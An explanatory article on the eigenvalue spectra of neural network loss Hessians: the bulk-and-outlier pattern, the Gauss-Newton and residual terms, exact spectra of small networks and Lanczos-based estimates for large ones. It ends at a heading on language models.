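# Hessian eigenvalue spectra at neural network minima

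## What the Hessian and its eigenvalues measure

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to its weights. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the loss curves as the weights move along the corresponding eigenvector, and the full set of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Researchers mostly examine the spectrum at the end of training, when the weights are at or near a minimum of the loss. They find much the same pattern in very different networks, with a large majority of eigenvalues close to zero (the bulk) and a few large positive ones well apart from the rest (the outliers). *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) cites observations of this pattern from 1998 onwards.

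The Hessian is used in optimisation algorithms, in methods for deleting weights that a network can spare, and in measures meant to predict how well a trained network will do on new data (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026, *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*). The last use, which is contested, rests on the idea that flat minima, where the curvature is low, generalise better than sharp ones.

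### Weights, loss and gradient

A network with p weights is a function f(w, x), where x is an input such as an image and w is the list of weights. A loss function ℓ scores the output against the correct answer, or target, t. Two choices are common. The squared loss is half the squared difference between output and target, and the cross-entropy loss, for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The training loss is the average over the N training examples:

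L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(w, xᵢ), tᵢ)

Since the data are fixed, L depends only on the weights. One can picture it as a landscape over a p-dimensional space, where each point is a choice of values for all the weights and the height is the network's average error with those values.

The gradient g is the list of the p first derivatives of L, one per weight. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly replaces w with w − ηg, where the small number η is the learning rate. The gradient is zero at a minimum, but also at a maximum and at a saddle, a point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Telling these apart requires second derivatives.

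The Hessian H is a p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ, the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. A small move d in the weights therefore changes the gradient by approximately Hd (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Second Derivatives, Bilinear Maps, and Hessian Matrices*). The order of differentiation makes no difference for a smooth function, so H is symmetric and has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then Hv = λv, so moving the weights along v changes the gradient only along v, at the rate λ. These results assume that the second derivatives exist, which they don't at the kinks of the ReLU activation function. For a network of 10 million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, far too many to compute and store in ordinary practice.

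### Curvature along an eigenvector

The second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss near a point w by a quadratic function of the step d:

L(w + d) = L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd + (terms that shrink faster than the square of the step's length)

Let d be a step of length s along an eigenvector v of length 1. Then dᵀHd = s²vᵀHv = λs². Where the gradient is zero the linear term drops out, and the loss changes by

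λs²/2.

Under the quadratic approximation, a step of length 0.1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ = 100 raises the loss by 0.5. With λ = 0.001, a step of the same length raises it by 0.000005. Raising the loss by 0.5 in this flatter direction would take a step of length about 32, some 316 times as long, and the quadratic approximation may not hold over that distance. For a step with components c₁, c₂ and so on along several eigenvectors, the predicted change in loss is half the sum of the terms λᵢcᵢ².

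Unequal curvature slows training. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. The distance shrinks only if ηλ is between 0 and 2, so the learning rate must be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, the limit is 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance along that eigenvector falls to zero in one step, while the distance along an eigenvector with λ = 0.001 takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

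Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, compares curvatures at the optimum of a small linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. The curvature is 1.36 in the direction that scales all the weights up together, and 0.00042 in a direction that rotates the code. Rotating the code and undoing the rotation in the second layer leaves the rebuilt input unchanged, so only a mild penalty on the weights makes one rotation better than another. Gradient descent came close to the lowest possible loss very quickly, then took far longer to find the right rotation. That rotation hardly affects the loss, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants the code itself to be meaningful.

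Training usually stops before the gradient is exactly zero, and in flat directions the remaining slope can affect the loss more than the curvature does. Suppose the slope along an eigenvector and its eigenvalue are both 0.001. For a step of length s, the linear term is 0.001s and the quadratic term is 0.0005s², so the linear term is larger for every step shorter than 2. With the same slope and an eigenvalue of 100, the quadratic term is larger for every step longer than 0.00002.

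### What the signs establish

At a point where the gradient is zero, the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues can classify the point. If all of them are positive, every short step raises the loss, and the point is a strict local minimum. If any eigenvalue is negative, a short step either way along its eigenvector lowers the loss, so the point is not a minimum. If there are also positive eigenvalues, it is a saddle. If some eigenvalues are zero and none are negative, the signs alone don't determine whether the point is a minimum.

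When the Hessian at a critical point has some zero eigenvalues and no negative ones, its eigenvalues are not enough to determine whether the point is a minimum. This requires higher derivatives or other information about the function. For example, x⁴, 0 and −x⁴ all have zero slope and zero second derivative at x = 0, but x⁴ has a strict minimum there, the constant function is flat, and −x⁴ has a maximum. Positive eigenvalues in other directions do not remove the ambiguity. The functions x² + y⁴, x² and x² − y⁴ all have eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin, which is a minimum of the first two but a saddle point of the third.

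Grosse describes the usual Hessian spectrum of a neural network during training as some large positive eigenvalues, some small positive ones, some small negative ones and a great many zeros. Large negative eigenvalues disappear early because the optimiser descends quickly in those directions. The test for a strict minimum requires every eigenvalue to be positive, so it almost never applies to a network with more weights than it needs. The small negative eigenvalues also mean that many of the points that papers call minima are not actually minima.

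### The Gauss-Newton term and the residual term

Curvature in the loss has two origins: the loss function is curved as a function of the network's output, and the output is itself a curved function of the weights. The product rule separates them. Take one example, one output f and the squared loss ½(f − t)², and write r = f − t for the residual, the error on that example. The first derivative with respect to wᵢ is r ∂f/∂wᵢ. Differentiating again, with respect to wⱼ, gives

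(∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ) + r ∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ.

The Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian is the average over examples of the products of first derivatives, and the residual term is the average of the products of residuals with second derivatives. For several outputs and other losses, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, write the Gauss-Newton term for each example as JᵀAJ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the residual term, the derivative of the loss with respect to each output replaces the residual r.

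Under the squared loss, the Gauss-Newton curvature along a direction is the average, over examples, of the squared rate at which the output changes in that direction. This average cannot be negative, so the Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues. The same holds for cross-entropy and any other loss that is convex in the outputs. The Hessian can therefore have negative eigenvalues only because of the residual term, whose curvature can be positive or negative. Replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current weights would leave only the Gauss-Newton term in the Hessian, because the second derivatives of a linear function are zero.

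The residual term vanishes when the outputs fit every target exactly. Grosse points out that this can fail even at a minimum, because a network too small to fit its training set still has errors at its best weights, which leaves the Gauss-Newton term inexact. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) meets the condition by using a loss that compares the network's outputs with a fixed record of the trained network's outputs. Every residual is therefore zero at the trained weights, and JᵀJ alone gives the flat directions.

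With cross-entropy the fit is never exact, because the probability of the correct class approaches 1 without reaching it. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one probability q. With respect to the raw output score, the loss has a slope of magnitude 1 − q and a curvature of q(1 − q). At q = 0.9 these are 0.1 and 0.09; at q = 0.999 they are 0.001 and 0.000999. The slope multiplies the residual term and the curvature multiplies the Gauss-Newton term, so both factors shrink together. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to zero as the predictions converge to the labels. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) uses the Gauss-Newton term to explain a fall in sharpness late in training. Once a network classifies most examples correctly, gradient descent can lower the loss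 further just by scaling up the last layer, which makes the network more confident and the loss flatter without necessarily changing any classification. The same paper finds empirically that the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is an excellent approximation to the sharpness. The shrinking factors alone don't explain this, because they would not make the residual term small relative to the Gauss-Newton term.

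### A loss with two weights

The loss (ab − 1)²/2 is the smallest example that shows all of this. It is the loss of a network with one input, fixed at 1, and one hidden unit without an activation function. The weight into the unit is a, the weight out of it is b, and the target is 1. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) study the same kind of network with any number of layers in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*.

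The slopes are (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. Differentiating again gives a Hessian with b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 off it. At a = b = 1, all four entries equal 1. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) has the same matrix, but its printed formula gives a non-zero eigenvalue of 4 at this point instead of 2. The value 2 agrees with a lemma in Gan's *Product-Stability* (2026) for losses that depend only on a product of two weights.

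Every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits the target perfectly. These pairs form a curve that passes through (1, 1) in the direction (1, −1), which is the direction with eigenvalue zero. It is called a null direction because the Hessian maps it to zero. The loss stays at exactly zero along the curve, but it rises slightly along a straight line in the null direction because the curve bends away from the line. A straight step of length s gives ab = 1 − s²/2 and a loss of s⁴/8, or 0.0000125 for s = 0.1. A step of the same length along (1, 1) raises the loss to 0.0107, close to the estimate λs²/2 = 0.01. The point (1, 1) is a minimum because the loss is a square and cannot fall below zero, but it is not a strict minimum because the loss is also zero at nearby points on the curve. The eigenvalues 2 and 0 alone are not enough to establish either fact.

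The Hessian has the same two eigenvectors at other points with a = b, so the Gauss-Newton and residual terms are easy to follow separately. Each sum below adds the Gauss-Newton part and the residual part to give the Hessian eigenvalue.

| Weights | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Saddle |
| a = b = ½ | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 | 0 + 0.75 = 0.75 | On a slope |
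| a = b = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Minimum, in a valley |

The origin is a saddle point, but the gradient and the Gauss-Newton term are both zero there, so the loss would look flat to anyone who examined only the Gauss-Newton term.

### Sharpness, trace, rank and density

A spectrum of millions of eigenvalues needs summarising, and authors commonly report one of four quantities.

The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. At a minimum of the loss, it determines the most that a small step of a given length can raise the loss. It does not measure how many other directions are steep, or nearly so. In their paper on *PyHessian*, a software package for Hessian computations, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) warn that the top eigenvalues may not represent how the loss behaves in a network with millions of weights.

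The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and also the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Singh and his co-authors relate it to the average case. If independent random noise of variance σ² is added to every weight, the expected rise in loss at a minimum is σ²/2 times the trace, for small σ. The trace does not show how the curvature is distributed. Suppose one network of 100,000 weights has a single eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero, while another of the same size has every eigenvalue equal to 0.001. Both have a trace of 100, so small random noise raises their loss by the same amount on average, but their sharpness differs by a factor of 100,000. Negative eigenvalues also cancel positive ones, so the saddle at the origin in the two-weight example has a trace of zero, as a flat surface would.

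The rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, and p minus the rank is the number of independent null directions. The rank is 1 at a = b = 1. It does not depend on the size of the non-zero eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue of 0.000001 counts as much as one of 100. On a computer, rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers, so the reported rank depends on the threshold below which the analyst treats an eigenvalue as zero.

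The eigenvalue density is a histogram of the whole spectrum, so it keeps more information than the top eigenvalues or the trace. Each eigenvalue contributes a spike of weight 1/p at its position. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) replaces each spike with a narrow bell curve of width σ, which makes it possible to estimate the density for large networks. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) prefers the density to the top eigenvalues and the trace, which it considers somewhat unreliable for comparing different networks.

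Even an exact eigenvalue density omits the eigenvectors, so it cannot show which weights a steep direction involves. It also makes outliers hard to see, since ten of them in a network of 10 million weights account for a millionth of the area under the curve. Smoothing blurs the region near zero, where most of the eigenvalues lie. With σ = 0.01, eigenvalues of 0.001, 0 and −0.001 produce practically the same curve, although at a point of zero gradient the −0.001 would rule out a minimum.

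## Exact spectra of small trained networks

For a network with a few thousand weights, a computer can build the whole Hessian and find every eigenvalue. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere gives column j. Automatic differentiation can compute this Hessian-vector product without first building the matrix, so p products give the full Hessian of a network with p weights. The method involves no sampling or smoothing, so even a single negative eigenvalue among thousands remains visible. Memory and computation limit it to small networks. With 8,070 weights, the Hessian has 65 million entries and fills about half a gigabyte. A network with ten times as many weights needs a hundred times the memory and roughly a thousand times the computation to find the eigenvalues.

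### Handwritten digits and two clusters

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, computed exact spectra before and after training. Their first networks had two hidden layers of ReLU units and were trained with full-batch gradient descent to classify 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Such a network has 8,070 parameters when each hidden layer has 10 units. After training, almost all the eigenvalues were at or near zero, and widening the hidden layers only added more there. Replacing the images with random patterns, in the same architecture, changed the spectrum both before and after training.

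The next experiment used points in a plane, drawn from two Gaussian clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The networks had hidden layers of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 units, giving 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 weights respectively. In every network, two eigenvalues were separate from the bulk, and the extra eigenvalues in the larger networks were all at or near zero. Training with the squared loss instead of cross-entropy gave the same results.

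Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained one network more than 5,000 times from different random starting weights to measure how much the largest eigenvalue varies by chance. When they spread the clusters out until they overlapped and the network could no longer separate them perfectly, the top two eigenvalues grew well beyond this variation. The weights had a similar overall size in every case, so larger weights alone cannot explain the growth. A likely reason is the factor q(1 − q) in the Gauss-Newton term for cross-entropy, where q is the probability given to the correct class. This factor stays large for points where the clusters overlap, because q stays well away from 0 and 1.

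From these results, the three authors suggested that the architecture governs the bulk and the data govern the outliers. The two-cluster problem has two classes, two input coordinates and two outputs, so it cannot show which feature of the data determines the number of outliers.

### Counting outliers by class

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) varied the number of classes separately. They drew 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, one per class, and trained networks with 4,022 to 5,510 weights. If the examples within a class are very similar, their contributions to the Gauss-Newton term are too, so that term should have about one large eigenvalue per class. The main text reports that the number of eigenvalues above a visible gap exactly matched the number of classes.

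The appendix is less tidy. It counts outliers by three rules, which put the cutoff at the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, at the largest ratio between them, or at the bend in a plot of the ranked eigenvalues. The 15 ReLU runs listed there give these totals:

| Cutoff rule | Exact matches | Within one of the number of classes | Worst miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 6 | 11 | 2 outliers for 20 classes |
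| Largest ratio | 0 | 7 | 3 outliers for 20 classes |
| Bend in the plot | 6 | 13 | 15 outliers for 10 classes |

Four further runs used tanh, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU. Counting outliers by the largest difference gave 2, 2, 2 and 3 outliers for 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes. The evidence therefore supports a rough link between the number of classes and the number of outliers in ReLU networks, though the exact count depends on the cutoff used to separate outliers from the other eigenvalues.

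The same study trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, and the upper end of the spectrum kept its shape as the networks grew. It did change with batch size in a small convolutional network, where batches of 512 images produced the same number of outliers as batches of 10, but larger ones.

### Eighteen weights at a known minimum

Arjevani returns to the two clusters and studies the spectrum at a minimum that can be written down explicitly. The loss is the expected loss over the data distribution instead of the average over a finite sample. Let s = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the input coordinates. In the smallest of the 2016 networks, one unit in the first hidden layer can compute the positive part of s and the other the positive part of −s. The second layer passes these on, and the outputs are −s and s. For clusters with a standard deviation of 1, these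 outputs give the best possible prediction at every point.

The loss at this minimum is about 0.193 because the clusters overlap, so no network can classify every point correctly. The predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the errors at each input average to zero. The residual term therefore vanishes from the Hessian of the expected loss, leaving only the Gauss-Newton term, which has no negative eigenvalues.

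Of the 18 eigenvalues, 12 are exactly zero and six are positive. Many of the zeros arise because weights can change without changing the outputs; two weights in the second layer, for instance, only push an inactive unit further below zero. The counts hold for a whole family of minima, and Arjevani also gives them for versions of the network with fewer biases, the constants added to a unit's input:

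| Biases included | Weights | Zero eigenvalues | Positive eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 4, in two equal pairs |
| Hidden layers only | 16 | 10 | 6, in three equal pairs |
| Hidden layers, plus one value shared by both outputs | 17 | 11 | 6, in three equal pairs |
| All | 18 | 12 | 6: one equal pair and four single values |

The paired eigenvalues come from the symmetry of the problem. Giving each output its own bias splits the largest pair, which would explain the two outliers reported in 2016. The remaining pair corresponds to parameter changes that make the first layer respond to x₁ − x₂, which contains no information about the class.

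In Arjevani's experiments, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, consistently reached this family. In wider networks it reached copies of the family, with the spare weights adding flat directions. This agrees with what Sagun, Bottou and LeCun saw when they widened their networks, although the individual eigenvalues may differ because the 2016 runs used plain gradient descent on a finite sample, and automatic differentiation omits what activation boundaries contribute to the curvature of the expected loss.

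The analysis extends to k clusters, with k input coordinates, 2k units in each hidden layer and no biases. For k = 15, the network has 1,800 weights. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, the Hessian at the minimum studied has 960 eigenvalues that are exactly zero and 840 that are positive. Only 2k − 1 of the positive eigenvalues, here 29, stay bounded away from zero as k grows. Moving the centres to random positions splits an eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times into k − 1 separate outliers. This is close to the number Sagun and colleagues expected, which was one per class.

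### One output, many outliers

In Arjevani's regression task, the number of outliers grows in proportion to the input dimension d, even though the network has a single output. The inputs are d independent standard normal numbers, and the target is the sum of the positive ones. The network has two hidden layers of d ReLU units and can fit the target perfectly. The largest eigenvalue is of order d², and the other eigenvalues that grow without limit as d increases are of order d. The number of outliers therefore does not always equal the number of classes or outputs.

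Exactly d(d + 2) eigenvalues are zero at a family of perfect minima when d is at least 4. With d = 10, there are 120 zero and 111 positive eigenvalues among 231 weights. Many of the positive ones are moderate in size. If the first-layer weights form the identity matrix, Arjevani's formula for the curvature gives 36 eigenvalues equal to ½ − 1/π, about 0.18, and 35 equal to ½ + 1/π, about 0.82. (These values are for the squared error without the factor ½.) These eigenvalues do not shrink as d grows, but they would look close to zero on a plot scaled to fit an eigenvalue of order d².

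### Are the eigenvalues positive and mostly tiny?

Most of the 18-weight network's eigenvalues are exactly zero, whereas most are small and positive in a network studied by Kühn and Rosenow (2026) in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*. They used the outputs of a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units, three outputs and random weights as the targets for a second network of the same design. The second network's loss is zero when its weights equal the first's, so the minimum is known exactly. Of the 460 eigenvalues there, 20 are exactly zero because of the rescaling symmetry, 63 are large, and the remaining 377 are small and positive.

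Rounding makes it hard to tell an eigenvalue of exactly zero from a small positive one. The relative error of one operation is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision, according to *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (2022). Errors in computed eigenvalues scale with the largest eigenvalue. If the largest is 10, an exact zero may be computed as roughly 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision or 10⁻⁶ in single precision, with either sign, and the error grows somewhat as operations accumulate. Rounding of this size would not explain a computed eigenvalue of −0.001, which is much further from zero.

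*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) bounds the numerical error in computed eigenvalues. It rebuilds the Hessian from the computed eigenvalues and eigenvectors, then measures how much the result differs from the original and how far the eigenvectors are from being perpendicular. These two measurements give a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. The method can prove that a point is a strict minimum, but it cannot prove that an eigenvalue is exactly zero, because any margin of error around zero includes both positive and negative values. The exact zeros in the 18-weight and 460-weight networks are instead derived algebraically.

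Negative eigenvalues appeared in both early studies. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun stopped their two-cluster runs when the gradient norm was about 10⁻⁴ and noted that some small negative eigenvalues remained. In 2017, Sagun and colleagues trained well past the point where the loss had stopped falling meaningfully and still found negative eigenvalues, orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. The share of eigenvalues that were negative stayed constant as the network widened. They concluded that training had not reached a local minimum.

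If training stops before it reaches a minimum, an eigenvalue that is exactly zero at the minimum can come out slightly positive or negative. Kühn and Rosenow illustrate this with the loss (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. At the point (1, 0), the curvature along the circle, in the y direction, is zero. At a nearby point (x, 0), the curvature in that direction is 4(x² − 1), which is about 0.008 if training stops just outside the circle at x = 1.001 and about −0.008 if it stops just inside at x = 0.999. In this example, the error in the curvature is about as large as the remaining gradient.

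If this explanation is right, the negative eigenvalues should fade as training continues. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) tests this by training a network to various levels of loss, with different batch sizes and learning rates. The sum of the negative eigenvalues was proportional to the remaining training loss, which is consistent with their coming from the residual term.

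Some negative eigenvalues mark real saddles. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) compares the smallest eigenvalues at the end points of several training methods. Most lay close to zero, but A-SAM, a method designed to seek flat regions, produced a long negative tail from one set of starting points. A plot of the loss at the most extreme of these end points showed a clear saddle. The sign of a small eigenvalue therefore needs to be checked against the size of the gradient, the precision of the arithmetic and, where possible, the loss itself.

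The exact spectra include every eigenvalue, but they describe toy networks. All the minima known exactly come from artificial problems with Gaussian inputs, and the MNIST runs used 1,000 images and at most a few dozen hidden units per layer. Among these networks, the share of eigenvalues that are exactly zero ranges from 4% in the 460-weight network to 67% in the 18-weight one, so neither figure can be used to predict the share in a network with millions of weights.

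## Estimated spectra of large networks and language models

For a network with millions or billions of weights, researchers estimate the spectrum from Hessian-vector products, typically between ten and about two thousand of them. The usual method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, locates the outliers well but is much less reliable for the small eigenvalues, which claims about flatness depend on.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

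An exact Hessian-vector product Hv takes two rounds of differentiation. A program computes the gradient g of the loss L, forms the number gᵀv with the vector v held fixed, and differentiates that number with respect to every weight. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is Σⱼ(∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ)vⱼ, which is entry i of Hv. This takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

The second round passes back through the gradient computation, so the program must keep a record of it. Software that spreads a large language model across many GPUs usually discards this record to save memory. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) kept it by using a simpler scheme, which puts different layers on different GPUs and leaves most of the GPUs idle at any moment. One product for a model with 70 billion weights took about three hours on eight GPUs.

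Finite differences avoid the second round by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this formula because it needs only two ordinary gradients, which standard training software already provides. On a model with 32 billion weights, it was about four times as fast as HessFormer. If the step size ε is too large, the estimate includes changes in curvature between the two points where the gradients are computed. If it is too small, subtracting two nearly equal gradients magnifies rounding errors. Balancing the two errors gives a best step of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² in single precision. In tests on a model with 160 million weights, however, clear outliers appeared for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, while at 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵ the estimate looked like the spectrum of a random matrix.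 In a ReLU network, the two points may also lie on opposite sides of an activation boundary, which changes what the formula measures.

Computing a few Hessian-vector products at the end of training is feasible, but tracking curvature throughout a long run takes much more computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) treats direct measurement of sharpness as too compute-intensive for language models, and instead uses a proxy that requires less computation for models of up to 7 billion weights.

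### From products to a density

The Lanczos algorithm condenses the products into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian.

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁.
2. Compute Hq₁. Its component along q₁ is α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁. Subtract that component, call the length of the remainder β₁, and divide the remainder by β₁ to get q₂.
3. Compute Hq₂, subtract its components along q₂ and q₁, and scale the remainder to get q₃. Continue in the same way. Because H is symmetric, each new product has no component along any older vector, at least in exact arithmetic.
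4. After m steps, build an m × m matrix T with the α values on the diagonal, the β values directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere.
5. Find the eigenvalues of T, which are called Ritz values. The weight of each Ritz value is the square of the first entry of its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. The m weights add up to 1.

If uᵢ is the Hessian's eigenvector for λᵢ, the starting vector q₁ gives λᵢ a weight of (q₁ᵀuᵢ)², which averages 1/p over random choices of q₁. The Ritz values and their weights reproduce the weighted averages of all powers of λ up to 2m − 1. In a crowded part of the spectrum, one Ritz value represents a group of eigenvalues, and its weight multiplied by p estimates the number of eigenvalues in the group.

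The network in the earlier example has 100,000 weights, with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero. After one step, its only Ritz value is α₁, typically about 0.001, which is the average eigenvalue. A network whose eigenvalues all equal 0.001 gives the same result. The second step distinguishes the two networks. In the first, the Ritz values become 100 and 0, with weights of about 0.00001 and 0.99999. In the other, the remainder after the first step is zero, so the recurrence stops with 0.001 as its only Ritz value.

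*Approximating spectral densities of large matrices* (2013) turns the result into a density by smoothing the weighted Ritz values with the usual bell curve and averaging over several random starting vectors. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* checks the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact calculation. With 90 steps and ten starting vectors, the area between the estimated and exact smoothed densities was 0.0012, where each density has a total area of 1.

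Larger matrices need fewer starting vectors, because a random vector overlaps with many eigenvectors and the fluctuations average out. A theorem in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) guarantees that, after about 12/t steps, the average distance by which the estimate misplaces the eigenvalues is below a fraction t of the spectrum's full range. For 150 million weights, 1,200 steps and one random vector are enough for an error of about 1%. This average is a lenient test for a Hessian. In the network with a single eigenvalue of 100, an estimate that put every eigenvalue at zero would have an error of only 0.001% of the range but would miss the sharpness. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature* (2022) acknowledges that the measure may be unsuitable when one region of the spectrum needs high precision. A recent survey, *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear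 algebra for scientific computing* (2026), still uses it to state its bound.

### Duplicate eigenvalues

Rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors q₁, q₂, … lose orthogonality. Once a new vector regains a component along an eigenvector that the recurrence has already found, the same eigenvalue appears again. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) describes these "ghost" Ritz values, which cluster near a single isolated eigenvalue. The copies share the true eigenvalue's weight, so a smoothed density changes little. However, they inflate a count of outliers, and each ghost takes a step that could have helped estimate the rest of the spectrum.

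The remedy, called reorthogonalisation, is to subtract from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones, which requires keeping every vector in memory. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, stored 1,200 vectors for a model of 150 million weights, which took about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. Without reorthogonalisation, their runs lost accuracy after about 100 steps, regardless of numerical precision. Granziol saw several ghosts within 25 steps on a model with 1.5 billion weights. When a model is too large for the vectors to be stored, Granziol therefore advises fewer than 20 steps, and often used 10.

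The precision of the stored vectors seems to matter more in long runs. Granziol and Juarev found that storing them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, hardly changed the spectrum, but Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with fp16, another 16-bit format.

### Why a spike at zero may be an unresolved tail

Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps of the method can resolve eigenvalues down to about the largest eigenvalue divided by m². Smaller eigenvalues blur together. Ten steps can therefore resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/100 of the largest, and 1,200 steps down to about 1/1,400,000.

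The square comes from the behaviour of polynomials. Each Lanczos vector is the starting vector multiplied by a polynomial in H whose degree rises by one at every step. To tell two eigenvalues apart, a polynomial must take different values at them. On an interval from 0 to λ₁, a bounded polynomial of degree m can change sharply within about λ₁/m² of either end, but in the middle it needs a distance of about λ₁/m. The Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues, so zero is at the end of its range, where the resolution is best. If the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues, zero is in the interior. Meterez and colleagues found wider error bands for the Hessian and estimate that resolving both extremes effectively halves the number of steps, which by their rule makes the smallest resolvable eigenvalue four times as large.

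Suppose a network has 150 million weights and its eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₁/2, λ₁/3 and so on, so none is zero. Ten steps would resolve roughly the first hundred and merge the rest, more than 99.9999% of the total, into a spike at zero. Even 1,200 steps would resolve only about 1% of the eigenvalues. Such a spike shows that most eigenvalues are small compared with the largest one, but not whether they are exactly zero or form a long tail of small positive values.

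### Image classifiers and the source of the outliers

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, applied the method to VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights. Papyan normally used 128 Lanczos steps and one random vector, without reorthogonalisation. To get sharper results, Papyan first used a separate algorithm to find the top C eigenvalues, where C is the number of classes, and removed them from the matrix so that the Lanczos steps could resolve the bulk. Across four standard image datasets, the spectrum again had a bulk near zero and roughly one outlier per class.

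Papyan also estimated the spectra of the Gauss-Newton and residual terms separately. The Gauss-Newton term had outliers in nearly the same places as the full Hessian, and the residual term had none, so the outliers come from the Gauss-Newton term. On the training data, most of the bulk came from the residual term, whose spectrum was almost symmetric about zero. On the test data, the upper end of the bulk came from the Gauss-Newton term.

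During training on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the Gauss-Newton term grew until the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until it was negligible compared with the residual term. Papyan never found the residual term negligible, although Sagun and colleagues had suggested it would be close to zero. The rule that the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue closely approximates the sharpness may therefore fail in classifiers trained this far.

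Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, refined the count of outliers. With C classes, the spectrum typically has one very large outlier, C − 1 smaller ones, and C(C − 1) still smaller ones, which may merge into a "mini-bulk" beside the main bulk. With ten classes, these groups contain 1, 9 and 90 outliers.

To explain the pattern, Papyan computed each example's gradient under its true label and under every other possible label. Averaging over examples gives one mean gradient for each pair of true class and hypothetical label. The overall mean produces the largest outlier, and the differences between classes produce the next C − 1. The differences between hypothetical labels within a class produce the mini-bulk, and the variation among individual examples produces the main bulk. Subtracting the matrix for any one of these components removes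 the corresponding outliers or bulk from the spectrum.

This explanation applies most directly to the Gauss-Newton term, since the residual term adds its own bulk to the full Hessian. It may also help explain why different cutoff rules gave Sagun and colleagues such different counts, since a cutoff could reasonably fall after 1, C or C² eigenvalues.

### Language models with up to 120 billion weights

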